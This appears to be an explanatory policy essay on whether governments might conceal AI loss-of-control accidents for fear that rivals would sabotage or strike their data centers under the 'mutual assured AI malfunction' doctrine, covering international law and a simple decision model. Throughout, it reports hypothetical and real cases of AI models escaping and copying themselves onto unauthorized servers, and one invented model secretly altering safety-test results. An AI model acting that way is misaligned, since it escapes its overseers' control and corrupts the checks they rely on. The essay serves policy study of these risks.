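# The fear that admitting an AI accident invites foreign sabotage or preventive strikes

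## The fear and the doctrine behind it

A government may hide a serious AI accident because it expects a foreign rival to respond to the news with sabotage, a cyberattack or a missile strike on its data centers. Embarrassment and commercial loss are probably more common reasons for secrecy. The fear of attack acquired a basis in published doctrine in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

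Suppose a government learns that one of its country's AI companies lost control of a model for two days. The model copied itself onto rented servers that the company did not know about and did work there that nobody had given it. Engineers then found and deleted the copies, all of them as far as they can tell. Officials have to decide whether to tell their main rival. Copies may have reached machines on the rival's territory, and the rival's specialists might spot what the company missed. But the rival would also learn that the other side is running systems its own engineers cannot control, and some of the rival's generals may conclude that the safest course is to disable the data center. This case is invented but no longer far-fetched. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST),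 a think tank, recounts in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

### Accidents, disclosure and kinds of attack

A loss-of-control event is an incident in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control, whether or not they regain it. Some definitions are narrower. In IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), loss of control begins when a model has strayed so far from its authorized limits that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers only catastrophic incidents and sorts them by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The two-day escape is milder than either, since ordinary engineering work ended it. It could still be a near-catastrophe, a loss-of-control event that someone stopped but that could have done very great harm, if the model could,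 say, have brought down a power grid. Secrecy is most practical for near-catastrophes, because a system that nobody can recapture will probably become visible abroad before long, whatever the government decides.

Disclosure means telling other governments, privately or publicly, that a loss-of-control event has happened, which is separate from reporting it at home. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify an agency of their own government within 24 hours, over a phone line open day and night for emergencies, and counts near-misses as incidents. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, recommends in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who speak up, and that developers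 and government departments coordinate better across borders. Reporting to one's own regulator carries little risk of provoking a foreign attack, and any danger would begin when another government learns of the event, through disclosure or a leak.

The attack that a disclosing government fears would usually be preventive. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan et al., 2006), a RAND study of US policy after the September 11 attacks, distinguishes preventive from pre-emptive attack. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes that its enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. It attacks preventively when the danger is further off but it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. The study's classic example is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility. International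 law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defense but usually does not accept prevention.

Karl Mueller, the lead author, later applied the idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He counts cyberattacks as well as armed force as preventive attacks, and the possible targets include data centers, chip factories, power plants, the models themselves and the people who build them. He concedes that this definition is loose. A strike after the two-day escape would fit it, because the escape would be over and the rival would be trying to prevent the next one. If copies of the model were still spreading, the strike would look more like pre-emption, except that no enemy state would be behind the threat.

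### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that works with AI developers. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deterrence is one of its three parts, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

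The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out the deterrence argument. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put every state in danger. Both outcomes leave the rivals worse off, so they have reason to threaten sabotage, or carry it out, before the project succeeds. The threat alone may be enough to stop the project.

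Hendrycks explained the mechanism in a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He said the owner of an AI that does AI research well could run 100,000 copies of it around the clock at 100 times human speed, while OpenAI, by his rough count, had about 200 researchers. The paper calls this an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A state that kept control of the result might develop missile defenses good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, but it might also lose control. Hendrycks noted that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think that possible, and said that other states "wouldn't like the sound of that". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*,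 add that even the project's allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

In the MAIM doctrine, a maiming attack is any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, from covert tampering with a training run to missile strikes. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he considers missile strikes "pretty needless", because an attacker could disable the power plant that feeds a data center. He wants data centers built away from cities so that such an attack would not black out a population.

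The paper had a forerunner in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which argued against a US race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman granted the racers' two assumptions, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. But they argued that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the systems. They also expected it to weaken liberal democracy. Hendrycks also argued against racing, telling Frazier and colleagues that the United States could no longer count on a large lead over China and that no state could hide a trillion-dollar data center in the desert from satellites.

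If a project keeps control of its AI, its owner gains at a rival's expense, but if it loses control, the owner is also a victim and wants the system stopped as much as anyone does. Hendrycks expects superpowers to cooperate over AI that could help build biological weapons, and doubts that they would turn to sabotage, because terrorists with such weapons would threaten all of them. The same reasoning could apply to an escaped model. The argument for sabotage to prevent a loss of control supports stopping a risky project before the loss happens. It is much less clear what it implies once control has been lost and the developers have recovered.

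### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The acronym echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which no nuclear power dares to attack another because the victim could still destroy the attacker in return. Hendrycks says he chose the name largely as an allusion. Under MAD the threatened blow is retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM it comes first, against a project that has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, and they liken it to US action against Iran's nuclear program. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but they need MAIM only to hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

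Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption. Under the definitions in *Striking First*, most of it would be prevention, as the Osirak raid was, and the Center for AI Safety itself writes of "preventive sabotage". The word matters because preemption is the kind of first strike that the law tolerates.

For a government with an accident to report, the important difference between MAD and MAIM is what triggers a response. Under MAD the trigger is an attack, so admitting to a fire in a missile silo gives no rival a reason to launch. Under MAIM the trigger is the state of the AI project itself, and loss of control is one of the two dangers that justify the doctrine. The government might not even recognize a rival's response. If the cooling failed at one of its data centers a month later, it might not know whether a foreign service was responsible.

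Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and judge four of them absent for AI and three doubtful. Most of the list concerns whether the threat would be clear and believable, but one item bears directly on accidents. A warhead is inert and very unlikely to launch without someone's order, whereas an advanced AI system may escape human control on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the list as a whole applies the standards of retaliatory deterrence to MAIM, which is not a form of retaliatory deterrence. That is a fair reply on retaliation and attribution, but it does not address the point about control, on which the two sides agree.

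### A debate about racing

The debate that followed in 2025 was about racing to superintelligence and dealt with accident disclosure mostly by implication. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues ties preventive attack to a rival's "real or imagined progress toward more advanced AI". Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an expected shift in the balance of power could tempt states into war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" world much like MAIM, which they expect to stay stable only while states can see well into each other's projects. They call the thinking about it nascent. The subject had not changed much a year later. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter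 conflict over the race by making the US AI industry harder to knock out.

Writers on accidents have focused on other problems. Gruetzemacher complains that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, which leaves little on what to do after an incident and even less on whom to tell.

The closest thing to a direct link between the two subjects is a reader's comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. The reader, who defends MAIM, writes that states have an incentive to cripple a rival's project when they face a large gap in capabilities or "a high perceived loss of control risk from a rival AI project". An admitted accident would presumably raise that perceived risk, but this is an inference from one remark about risk in general. The 2025 texts also give little sign that governments were already thinking this way. Hendrycks told Frazier and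 colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar yet.

### The fear as four links

Put together from these pieces, the fear has four links:

1. Disclosure supplies grounds for an attack.
2. Disclosure tells the rival something that it did not already know.
3. The rival could attack, and would.
4. The government foresees this and hides the event.

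The fear gives a government no reason for secrecy if the rival is not alarmed by the accident, has already learned of it from its spies, or cannot reach the data centers, because disclosure then adds no risk of attack. Secrecy also requires the government to control what becomes public. In the July 2026 case, Hugging Face announced the intrusion itself, and a joint disclosure with OpenAI followed five days later.

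Disclosure would bring on an attack only if the rival saw the accident as grounds for one, did not already know about the accident, and was able and willing to act. Suppose officials give the first condition even odds, and each later one even odds if those before it hold. They should then put the chance of an attack brought on by disclosure at one in eight. That may still be enough to keep them quiet, since an attack on a great power's data centers could lead to war.

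Officials can also hide an accident because they misjudge a rival that would not have attacked. Mueller argues that the actual pace of AI progress matters less for deterrence and stability than what decisionmakers believe about it. Likewise, good evidence that a rival would not attack after an accident changes a government's behavior only if the officials who hold the secret know of that evidence and trust it.

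## What would count as grounds for an attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set a low bar for sabotage in their 2025 paper on MAIM. They wrote that a state can expect to have its AI project disabled if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk, and they counted loss of control among those risks. Because the test is what a rival believes, an accident that only looked dangerous could meet it. Suppose five states are able to sabotage the project and each has a 5 percent chance of finding the accident unacceptable. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Real governments watch one another and would not judge independently, but it would still take only the most nervous of them to meet the test. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost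 hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

On a narrower reading, most accidents would not be grounds for an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, also wrote that states "seeking an AI monopoly while risking a loss of control" must assume that competitors will maim their projects. That wording gives no grounds for attacking a careless project that seeks no monopoly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates the argument in much the same way, with a rival's race to superintelligence provoking the attack. In this version, an accident matters mainly as a sign that a race is under way.

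### Where the red line lies

The narrow reading needs a red line, a stated or understood limit that would provoke a response if crossed. The main candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is intelligence recursion.

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a red line deters only if the unwanted outcome cannot happen without crossing it, and if the deterring state can monitor the line and state it clearly. He thinks recursion makes a poor line. It might finish before a rival could notice and respond, and it comes so late that it leaves little margin for error. It also has no clear starting point. Each new generation of models speeds up AI research a little more, so a state can approach full automation through steps that are each too small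 to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem, which deterrence theorists call salami slicing.

Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make a recursion possible, creates other problems. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers wanted that. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people add tools and tune it further. So a developer could cross an early line without meaning to or knowing it, and a foreign government would have to detect this from a distance.

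Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. If those projections prove wrong, they say, inspection arrangements could support earlier lines with wider margins. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems interested in finding out exactly where that limit lies. Laws that demand "reasonable" conduct work well enough even though the word is vague. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI", a loose term for human-level general AI, would be too vague to shape anyone's behavior, and they expect continuing talks between governments to sharpen the lines.

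The comparison with cyberattacks works because a government considering an attack can stay well short of an unclear threshold. A government whose system has already escaped can only decide whether to tell anyone. The vagueness that discourages racing would therefore also discourage disclosure, because officials could not look up whether their accident counts as grounds for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss this problem, but the talks they propose might reduce it if governments used them to say which accidents they would not treat as grounds.

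For now, custom protects a government that admits an AI accident better than any agreed rule on what justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja grant that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to follow strategic realities, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, admitting an accident will become riskier as more officials accept the doctrine.

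### Four accidents under the doctrine

Hendrycks and Khoja do not say how a rival should treat an accident that a government admits, so any verdict on a particular case has to be inferred from their arguments.

The easiest case to judge is a contained test escape, in which a model breaks out of its sealed environment during a safety test and reaches the developer's internal network, where engineers catch it within the hour. The doctrine gives a rival no reason to attack and hardly any to demand an inspection, because nobody has begun a recursion and the developer found the weakness by looking for it. Milder misbehavior by AI models is already public knowledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites cases from laboratories and from ordinary use. Yet in his April 2025 essay for MIRI, Abecassis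 asked why nobody was threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. A rival that wanted a pretext could call the escape an unacceptable risk, but the earlier misbehavior would already have given it one.

Suppose instead that engineers discover that a model in daily use inside the company has been secretly altering the results of safety tests. The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. They shut it down, which ends the immediate danger and removes most of the case for a strike. But MAIM targets projects, and this project continues, perhaps with newer models that the faulty one helped to train. A rival would reasonably want to know whether they share the fault. The doctrine suggests that the rival would demand an inspection, since *Superintelligence Strategy* lists the leverage to make such demands among the benefits of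 threatening sabotage. The rival would hold force in reserve in case the government refused.

The doctrine's case for attack is strongest when a company has halted a recursion late. Say the company lets its models design their successors for three weeks, finds that its engineers can no longer explain what the newest ones are doing, and stops. By disclosing this, its government would be admitting that the company crossed the one clear line in the doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would "clearly be warranted" against a huge fleet of AIs that is engineering the next generation on its own. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that the speed of a recursion makes attempting one a "bid for dominance" in a way that other AI development might not be.

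The company has already stopped the recursion, though, so an attack could only prevent a restart. A restart is a real danger because the company still has the models, the chips and the method, and if Abecassis is right about speed, a rival might not have time to respond to a second attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating in steps. They say that a state which hardens its project against sabotage and ignores demands for transparency confirms its belligerent intentions. By that reasoning, a rival should first demand to inspect, and attack only if the government refuses or the recursion resumes. The demand could still be painful, since inspectors would want to see the country's most valuable research.

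If the system is still at large, the danger the doctrine invokes is present, but striking the usual target, the data center that trained the system, would not stop copies running on rented servers in a dozen countries. The strike might also kill the engineers who understand the system best. Attacking the owner makes sense only if the system still depends on machines that the owner cannot or will not switch off. Otherwise the rival would gain more from the developer's logs and any method of recognizing the copies. In that case the doctrine supports demanding access to them, which a government that wants help catching the system has reason to grant.

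In all four cases, the severity of the accident matters less than whether a dangerous project continues after it. A government that could show the project had stopped would give a rival much weaker grounds for an attack than one that only announced the accident. But this does not restrain a rival that is frightened enough, because under the broader test its belief alone is sufficient.

### Armed force and self-defense

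International law restricts the rival much more. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, set out the rules in *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute article drawn from a 2024 book chapter. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. A state may still use force on another's territory with that state's consent or the Security Council's authorization. Otherwise, it may use force only in self-defense under Article 51, when it faces an actual or imminent armed attack, and that force must be necessary and proportionate.

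The ban on threats matters because MAIM relies on threats. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is a declared readiness to use it. A government that warned it would bomb any data center that lost control of its AI would probably violate the UN Charter even if it never attacked.

Corn and Jensen examined whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data on which China trains its AI. They concluded that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which rules out self-defense as a justification. An accident during that development would be even further from an armed attack, because no one would have decided to attack.

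The classic test of imminence comes from a British raid of 1837 that destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers call force against an imminent attack anticipatory, and force against a more distant one pre-emptive. The RAND study discussed earlier calls the second kind preventive. Some have tried to widen the test. Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue that if states used AI systems to help decide when to defend themselves, some pre-emptive attacks could count as anticipatory. They are writing about AI as an adviser on the use of force, and they call their own stance highly provocative.

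Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat of sabotage as proportionate self-defense. They expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an "imminent threat to their continued existence". Governments may well feel that way, but Hendrycks and Khoja use "imminent" for a danger that is grave and approaching, while in law it applies only to an armed attack that is about to begin. Their comparison, US action against Iran's nuclear program, involves the kind of force whose legality is most disputed.

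An accident that is over gives the weakest legal grounds. The law allows force in self-defense to stop an attack, but not in reprisal for one that has ended. A rival that struck after the two-day escape would have to argue that another escape was imminent and would do harm on the scale of an armed attack.

A system still at large is a harder case. If it were shutting down hospitals in the rival's country, the effects could match those of an armed attack even though no government had ordered it. The United States and some other countries claim a right to strike armed groups in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and a rival might stretch that claim to cover an AI system. The claim is controversial even when applied to terrorists. It would be weaker against a government that had disclosed the escape and asked for help, because that government would be hard to call unwilling.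 The government could also make foreign operations on its territory lawful by consenting to them.

If the two countries are already at war, the grounds for attacking a data center would be what it does for the armed forces. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) examines Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, which came amid claims that commercial cloud services were supporting AI-assisted military targeting. Buzatu argues that a commercial data center with such a role may in some circumstances be a lawful military target. An accident there would matter only if disclosing it revealed that the runaway system had been working for the military.

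### Sabotage below the threshold of force

Most of the sabotage a government has to fear after disclosing an AI accident would not count as a use of force. Corn and Jensen write in an article for the Lieber Institute that data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, probably falls below that threshold, as do the great majority of cyber operations, including disruptive ones. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed it, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

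The remaining rule is the one against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters that are the other's to decide. Corn and Jensen say the test is the intended outcome, so corrupting another state's data may be coercion if the attacker means to dictate that state's actions. On this view, an intelligence service that quietly slowed a rival's project might stay within the law. Sabotage meant to force the rival to abandon a line of research would be harder to justify legally, and changing a rival's behavior is the declared purpose of MAIM. Corn and Jensen nonetheless find no rule that makes cyber sabotage, or espionage, unlawful in itself.

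Governments also disagree about whether an intrusion into another country's computers breaks the law simply by violating its sovereignty. According to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026), their positions reflect a trade-off, because a binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but restricts its own operations abroad. The dispute now extends to computing infrastructure and to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A state with leading AI companies has a lot to protect but may also want to remain free to sabotage other states' systems.

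A rival may not need legal grounds for covert sabotage. It would also have no reason to explain itself in public, so an admitted accident would matter more as a motive than as a justification.

International law leaves more room for countermeasures. A state injured by another's unlawful act may respond with acts that would otherwise be unlawful. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed articles on state responsibility. Under those articles, countermeasures must aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, may not involve force, and must end once it complies. Corn and Jensen think most AI research breaks no rule that would justify countermeasures, and an accident does not by itself break one.

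Admitting an AI accident might be evidence of a breach if states had a duty to keep dangerous AI development under control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, examines whether international law already obliges states to address AI as a threat to human existence, a question it describes as a gap in the literature. It draws on the precautionary principle, under which states should respond to scientific uncertainty without waiting for conclusive evidence of harm. If such a duty exists, a government that admitted an AI had escaped under lax regulation would give its rivals grounds for countermeasures until it tightened the rules.

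### Necessity and the duty to warn

Necessity is the legal argument that best fits an accident, because it does not require that anyone did wrong. Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril and doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead necessity.

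One of the Commission's examples involves a bombing. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground outside British territorial waters and began spilling oil. After salvage attempts failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

The closest AI equivalent would be a rival breaking into foreign servers to delete copies of an escaped model while they were spreading. A missile strike on the developer's data center would be much harder to excuse. Unlike an abandoned wreck, a working data center on another state's territory may well be an essential interest of that state. The articles also do not let necessity excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, which the Commission says include the ban on aggression. A rival could not plead necessity if its own sabotage had helped cause the escape. Once engineers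 have deleted the last copy, there is no imminent peril, so necessity, like self-defense, no longer applies.

In 2001, the same Commission also wrote articles on preventing harm that crosses borders. Article 17 says that when a hazardous activity leads to an emergency, the state where it began must notify the states likely to be affected without delay and give them all the relevant information it has. This seems to apply to an escaped model that could bring down a neighbor's power grid, but the articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", and lawyers could argue about whether software qualifies. States have never turned the articles into a treaty. The articles also allow a government to withhold information vital to its national security, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can.

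The Corfu Channel case is an older precedent with firmer authority. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the minefield and was responsible for failing to warn approaching ships. It also held that this failure did not entitle the British navy to sweep the channel for mines without Albania's permission three weeks after the explosions, and that doing so violated Albanian sovereignty.

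A government that discloses an accident improves its legal position somewhat. It avoids breaching any duty to warn, and so denies a rival that ground for countermeasures. It also weakens any plea of necessity, because a rival that was warned and offered cooperation can hardly claim that a secret intrusion was the only way to protect itself. But the duty to warn does not give immunity to the state that issues the warning.

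### Treaties that would authorize force

Some writers would change the law so that attacking an AI project could be lawful. In the best-known proposal, published in *TIME* in 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was referring to a country outside the agreement that was deliberately building a cluster of AI chips. Katzke and Futerman, who quote the passage, doubt that a treaty would need such strong enforcement. They argue that the prospect of conflict might be enough once political leaders understood how dangerous the race was for everyone.

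Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, turned the idea into a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. This limit meets much of Abecassis's objection to red lines, since developers can count operations during training and inspectors can check the count. The draft is also explicit about force, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja value ambiguity. Scher and colleagues think that being clear about the consequences makes deterrence work better and lets them write limits on force into the text.

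Article XII sets the limits. It cites the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and authorizes "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. A state may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is working, or is about to work, toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it must first try sanctions and other pressure. It must also publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The agreement's governing council would review each action, and other parties would agree not to retaliate.

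If a company in a member state miscounts and trains a model past the limit, Article IV requires its government, on finding out, to halt the run and report it to the coalition's technical body. Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so if either of them reports such a run, its main rival will see the report. Under Article II, any unauthorized development beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. An honest mistake would thus look, on paper, like the conduct that Article XII allows others to attack.

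Halting the run would remove most of the danger, because Article XII is directed at activity that is under way or imminent. The government could still face consequences under Article XI, which lets the council respond to a violation by requiring closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, calling for sanctions, or recommending Protective Actions. Articles II to XIII don't reduce these consequences for a government that reports its own violation. The draft gives more protection to individuals who report violations, including public officials who disclose an accident their government is hiding. They would have a right against retaliation, and member states would offer them asylum.

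The agreement limits training, chips and research, so a model it permits, such as an older one, could escape a company's control without any violation. Other states would then have no clear right under Article XII to attack. But the government would not clearly have to report the escape either, because the duty to report accidents covers training runs over the limit and inadvertent discoveries in restricted research.

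## What a rival learns from disclosure and from silence

A rival that hears of an accident will base its response mainly on its own estimate of how dangerous the project is, whatever the law permits. Either disclosure or a long silence can raise or lower that estimate, so a government choosing between them has to guess what the rival would infer from each.

### What an admission reveals

An admission can show a rival how capable a project is, how poorly its developers control it, and where an attacker could get in.

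If a government reports the two-day escape, the rival learns that the model could find servers, copy itself onto them and keep working unaided, which few other sources would reveal. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a state can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centers from satellite images, but has far more trouble finding out which algorithms run there and what the resulting models can do. Learning this will get harder as developers keep their best models for internal use. A rival that had thought itself two years ahead might conclude from the escape that it was level or behind. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists strikes on AI infrastructure among the possible results of a gap in AI capability. The news can also reassure the rival, for example by revealing that the model spent its two days trying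 and failing to pay for more servers.

Barnett and Scher note that fear of another country's strategic advantage or of its misaligned AI could motivate sabotage, so the effect of news about poor control depends on which the rival fears more. An accident makes misalignment look more likely. But it may make a strategic advantage look less likely, at least for a while, because a project that cannot trust its own models has to slow down and will hesitate to give them military work. A rival that mainly feared domination could find the accident reassuring. How the escape was discovered also matters, because a developer gives some evidence of being in control if its own monitoring caught the model within an hour, but not if it heard of the escape from a stranger.

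An account of how the model got out may also show the rival's hackers how to get in. They could then corrupt a training run and hope the victim mistakes the damage for a second accident. A government can avoid most of this danger by fixing the weakness before describing it, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. That is harder when a system is still at large, because foreign engineers need to know how it spreads before they can stop it. Weak security might even make a rival more patient, because one that can keep watching has less reason to gamble on an attack. According to the LessWrong post, a state with spies inside its adversary's leading project would probably know that project's capabilities and plans fairly well.

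### When an attack would pay

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they are not advocating attacks on AI facilities, and that states already have the capabilities and incentives the paper describes.

Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project, left alone, ends in disaster for the rival. Let L be the loss it would then suffer, e the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The rival gains by attacking when

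p × e × L > C

or, put another way, when p is above a threshold, p* = C / (e × L).

All the numbers that follow are invented. A rival would lose 100 units in a disaster and 10 by attacking, and an attack would halve the chance of disaster. The threshold for attacking is then a disaster probability of 10 / 50, or 0.2. A rival that starts with an estimate of 0.05 leaves the project alone, because an attack would reduce its expected loss from disaster by only 2.5 units, less than the 10 it would lose by attacking.

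Now the government discloses an accident. Suppose the probability of such a disclosure is 0.6 if a project is heading for disaster and 0.1 if it is safe. Out of 1,000 projects like this one, 50 are heading for disaster, and 30 of those lead to a disclosure. So do 95 of the 950 safe ones. Dangerous projects therefore account for 30 of the 125 disclosures, and the rival raises its estimate that this project is heading for disaster to 0.24. An attack would now save the rival 12 units on average, more than the 10 it would lose by attacking.

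| Situation | p | e | C | Threshold p* | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | No |
| After the disclosure | 0.24 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Disclosure with a verified shutdown | 0.12 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | No |
| Disclosure after copies have spread | 0.24 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.50 | No |
| Verified shutdown, but the report shows attackers a way in | 0.12 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.09 | Yes |

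The verified shutdown only halves the estimate, because the company could start again. Once copies have spread, bombing or hacking the original data center removes only a fifth of the danger, so the rival would have to be at least 50 percent sure of disaster before an attack was worthwhile. In the last row, the technical details make sabotage more effective and also less risky, since a quiet intrusion is less likely to bring retaliation, and this is enough to undo the benefit of the shutdown.

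With these numbers, the disclosure changes the decision only for a rival whose initial estimate lay between 0.04 and 0.2. A rival with a lower estimate stays below the threshold even after the news, and one with a higher estimate already had reason to attack. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. A rival that put the loss at 1,000 units would have a threshold of 0.02, so at an estimate of 0.05 it would attack before hearing of any accident. Abecassis asked why nobody was sabotaging AI projects in 2025, and part of the answer may be that governments put the danger lower, or the cost of an attack higher, than the doctrine assumes. If the cost is greater than e × L, which is 50 in the original example, no disclosure could make an attack worthwhile.

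The result also depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous projects are six times as likely to produce a disclosure. Accidents probably happen more often in badly run projects, but reports come more often from developers who look for problems and disclose them. If the safe projects reported twice as often as in the example, the rival's estimate would rise only to about 0.14, and it would not attack. So each report becomes less alarming as careful developers report more.

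The inequality compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a rival could also wait and demand an inspection. In the example, a rival that attacks at once gains 2 units on average, and about three times out of four it hits a project that would have done no harm. If an inspection could show for certain whether the project was dangerous, a rival that waited for the result and attacked only a dangerous project would gain 0.24 × (50 − 10), or 9.6 units, on average. Waiting is better unless the rival sees more than about a 79 percent chance that a dangerous project would cause the disaster before the inspection was finished.

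The model also implies that a government may have reason to delay disclosure. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet built up backups. An attack would be most effective in that window, and so would help from abroad. Once copies have spread, an attack achieves little and disclosure becomes safer for the government. A government that cared only about avoiding an attack would therefore have some reason to keep quiet until the system was out of reach, which would be the worst time for everyone else to find out. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics aside, but he notes that dealing with an entrenched system will take either coordination between states or violations of their sovereignty.

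### Why reassurance is hard to believe

A shutdown lowers the rival's estimate only if the rival believes it is real. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why governments have trouble believing one another even when both would benefit. Fearon asks why rational governments fight, since war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. In his example, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, so Fearon concludes that the cause of war cannot be simply a lack of information, but must be "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure".

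Fear of attack is one reason a government might not disclose an AI accident. If Fearon is right, that secrecy might help cause the conflict the government was trying to avoid. But he was writing about military strength and the willingness to fight. Disclosing an accident mostly reveals weakness, so it may not deter a rival the way revealing hidden strength might.

Fearon argues that states fail to share information because they have an incentive to misrepresent it. They exaggerate their strength to win concessions, and conceal it when revealing it would leave them exposed. In his model, an announcement with no downside for the government making it has no effect on the other side, because a government would say whatever served it best, true or not. A signal is informative only if sending it has enough of a downside that a government in a different position might not want to send it.

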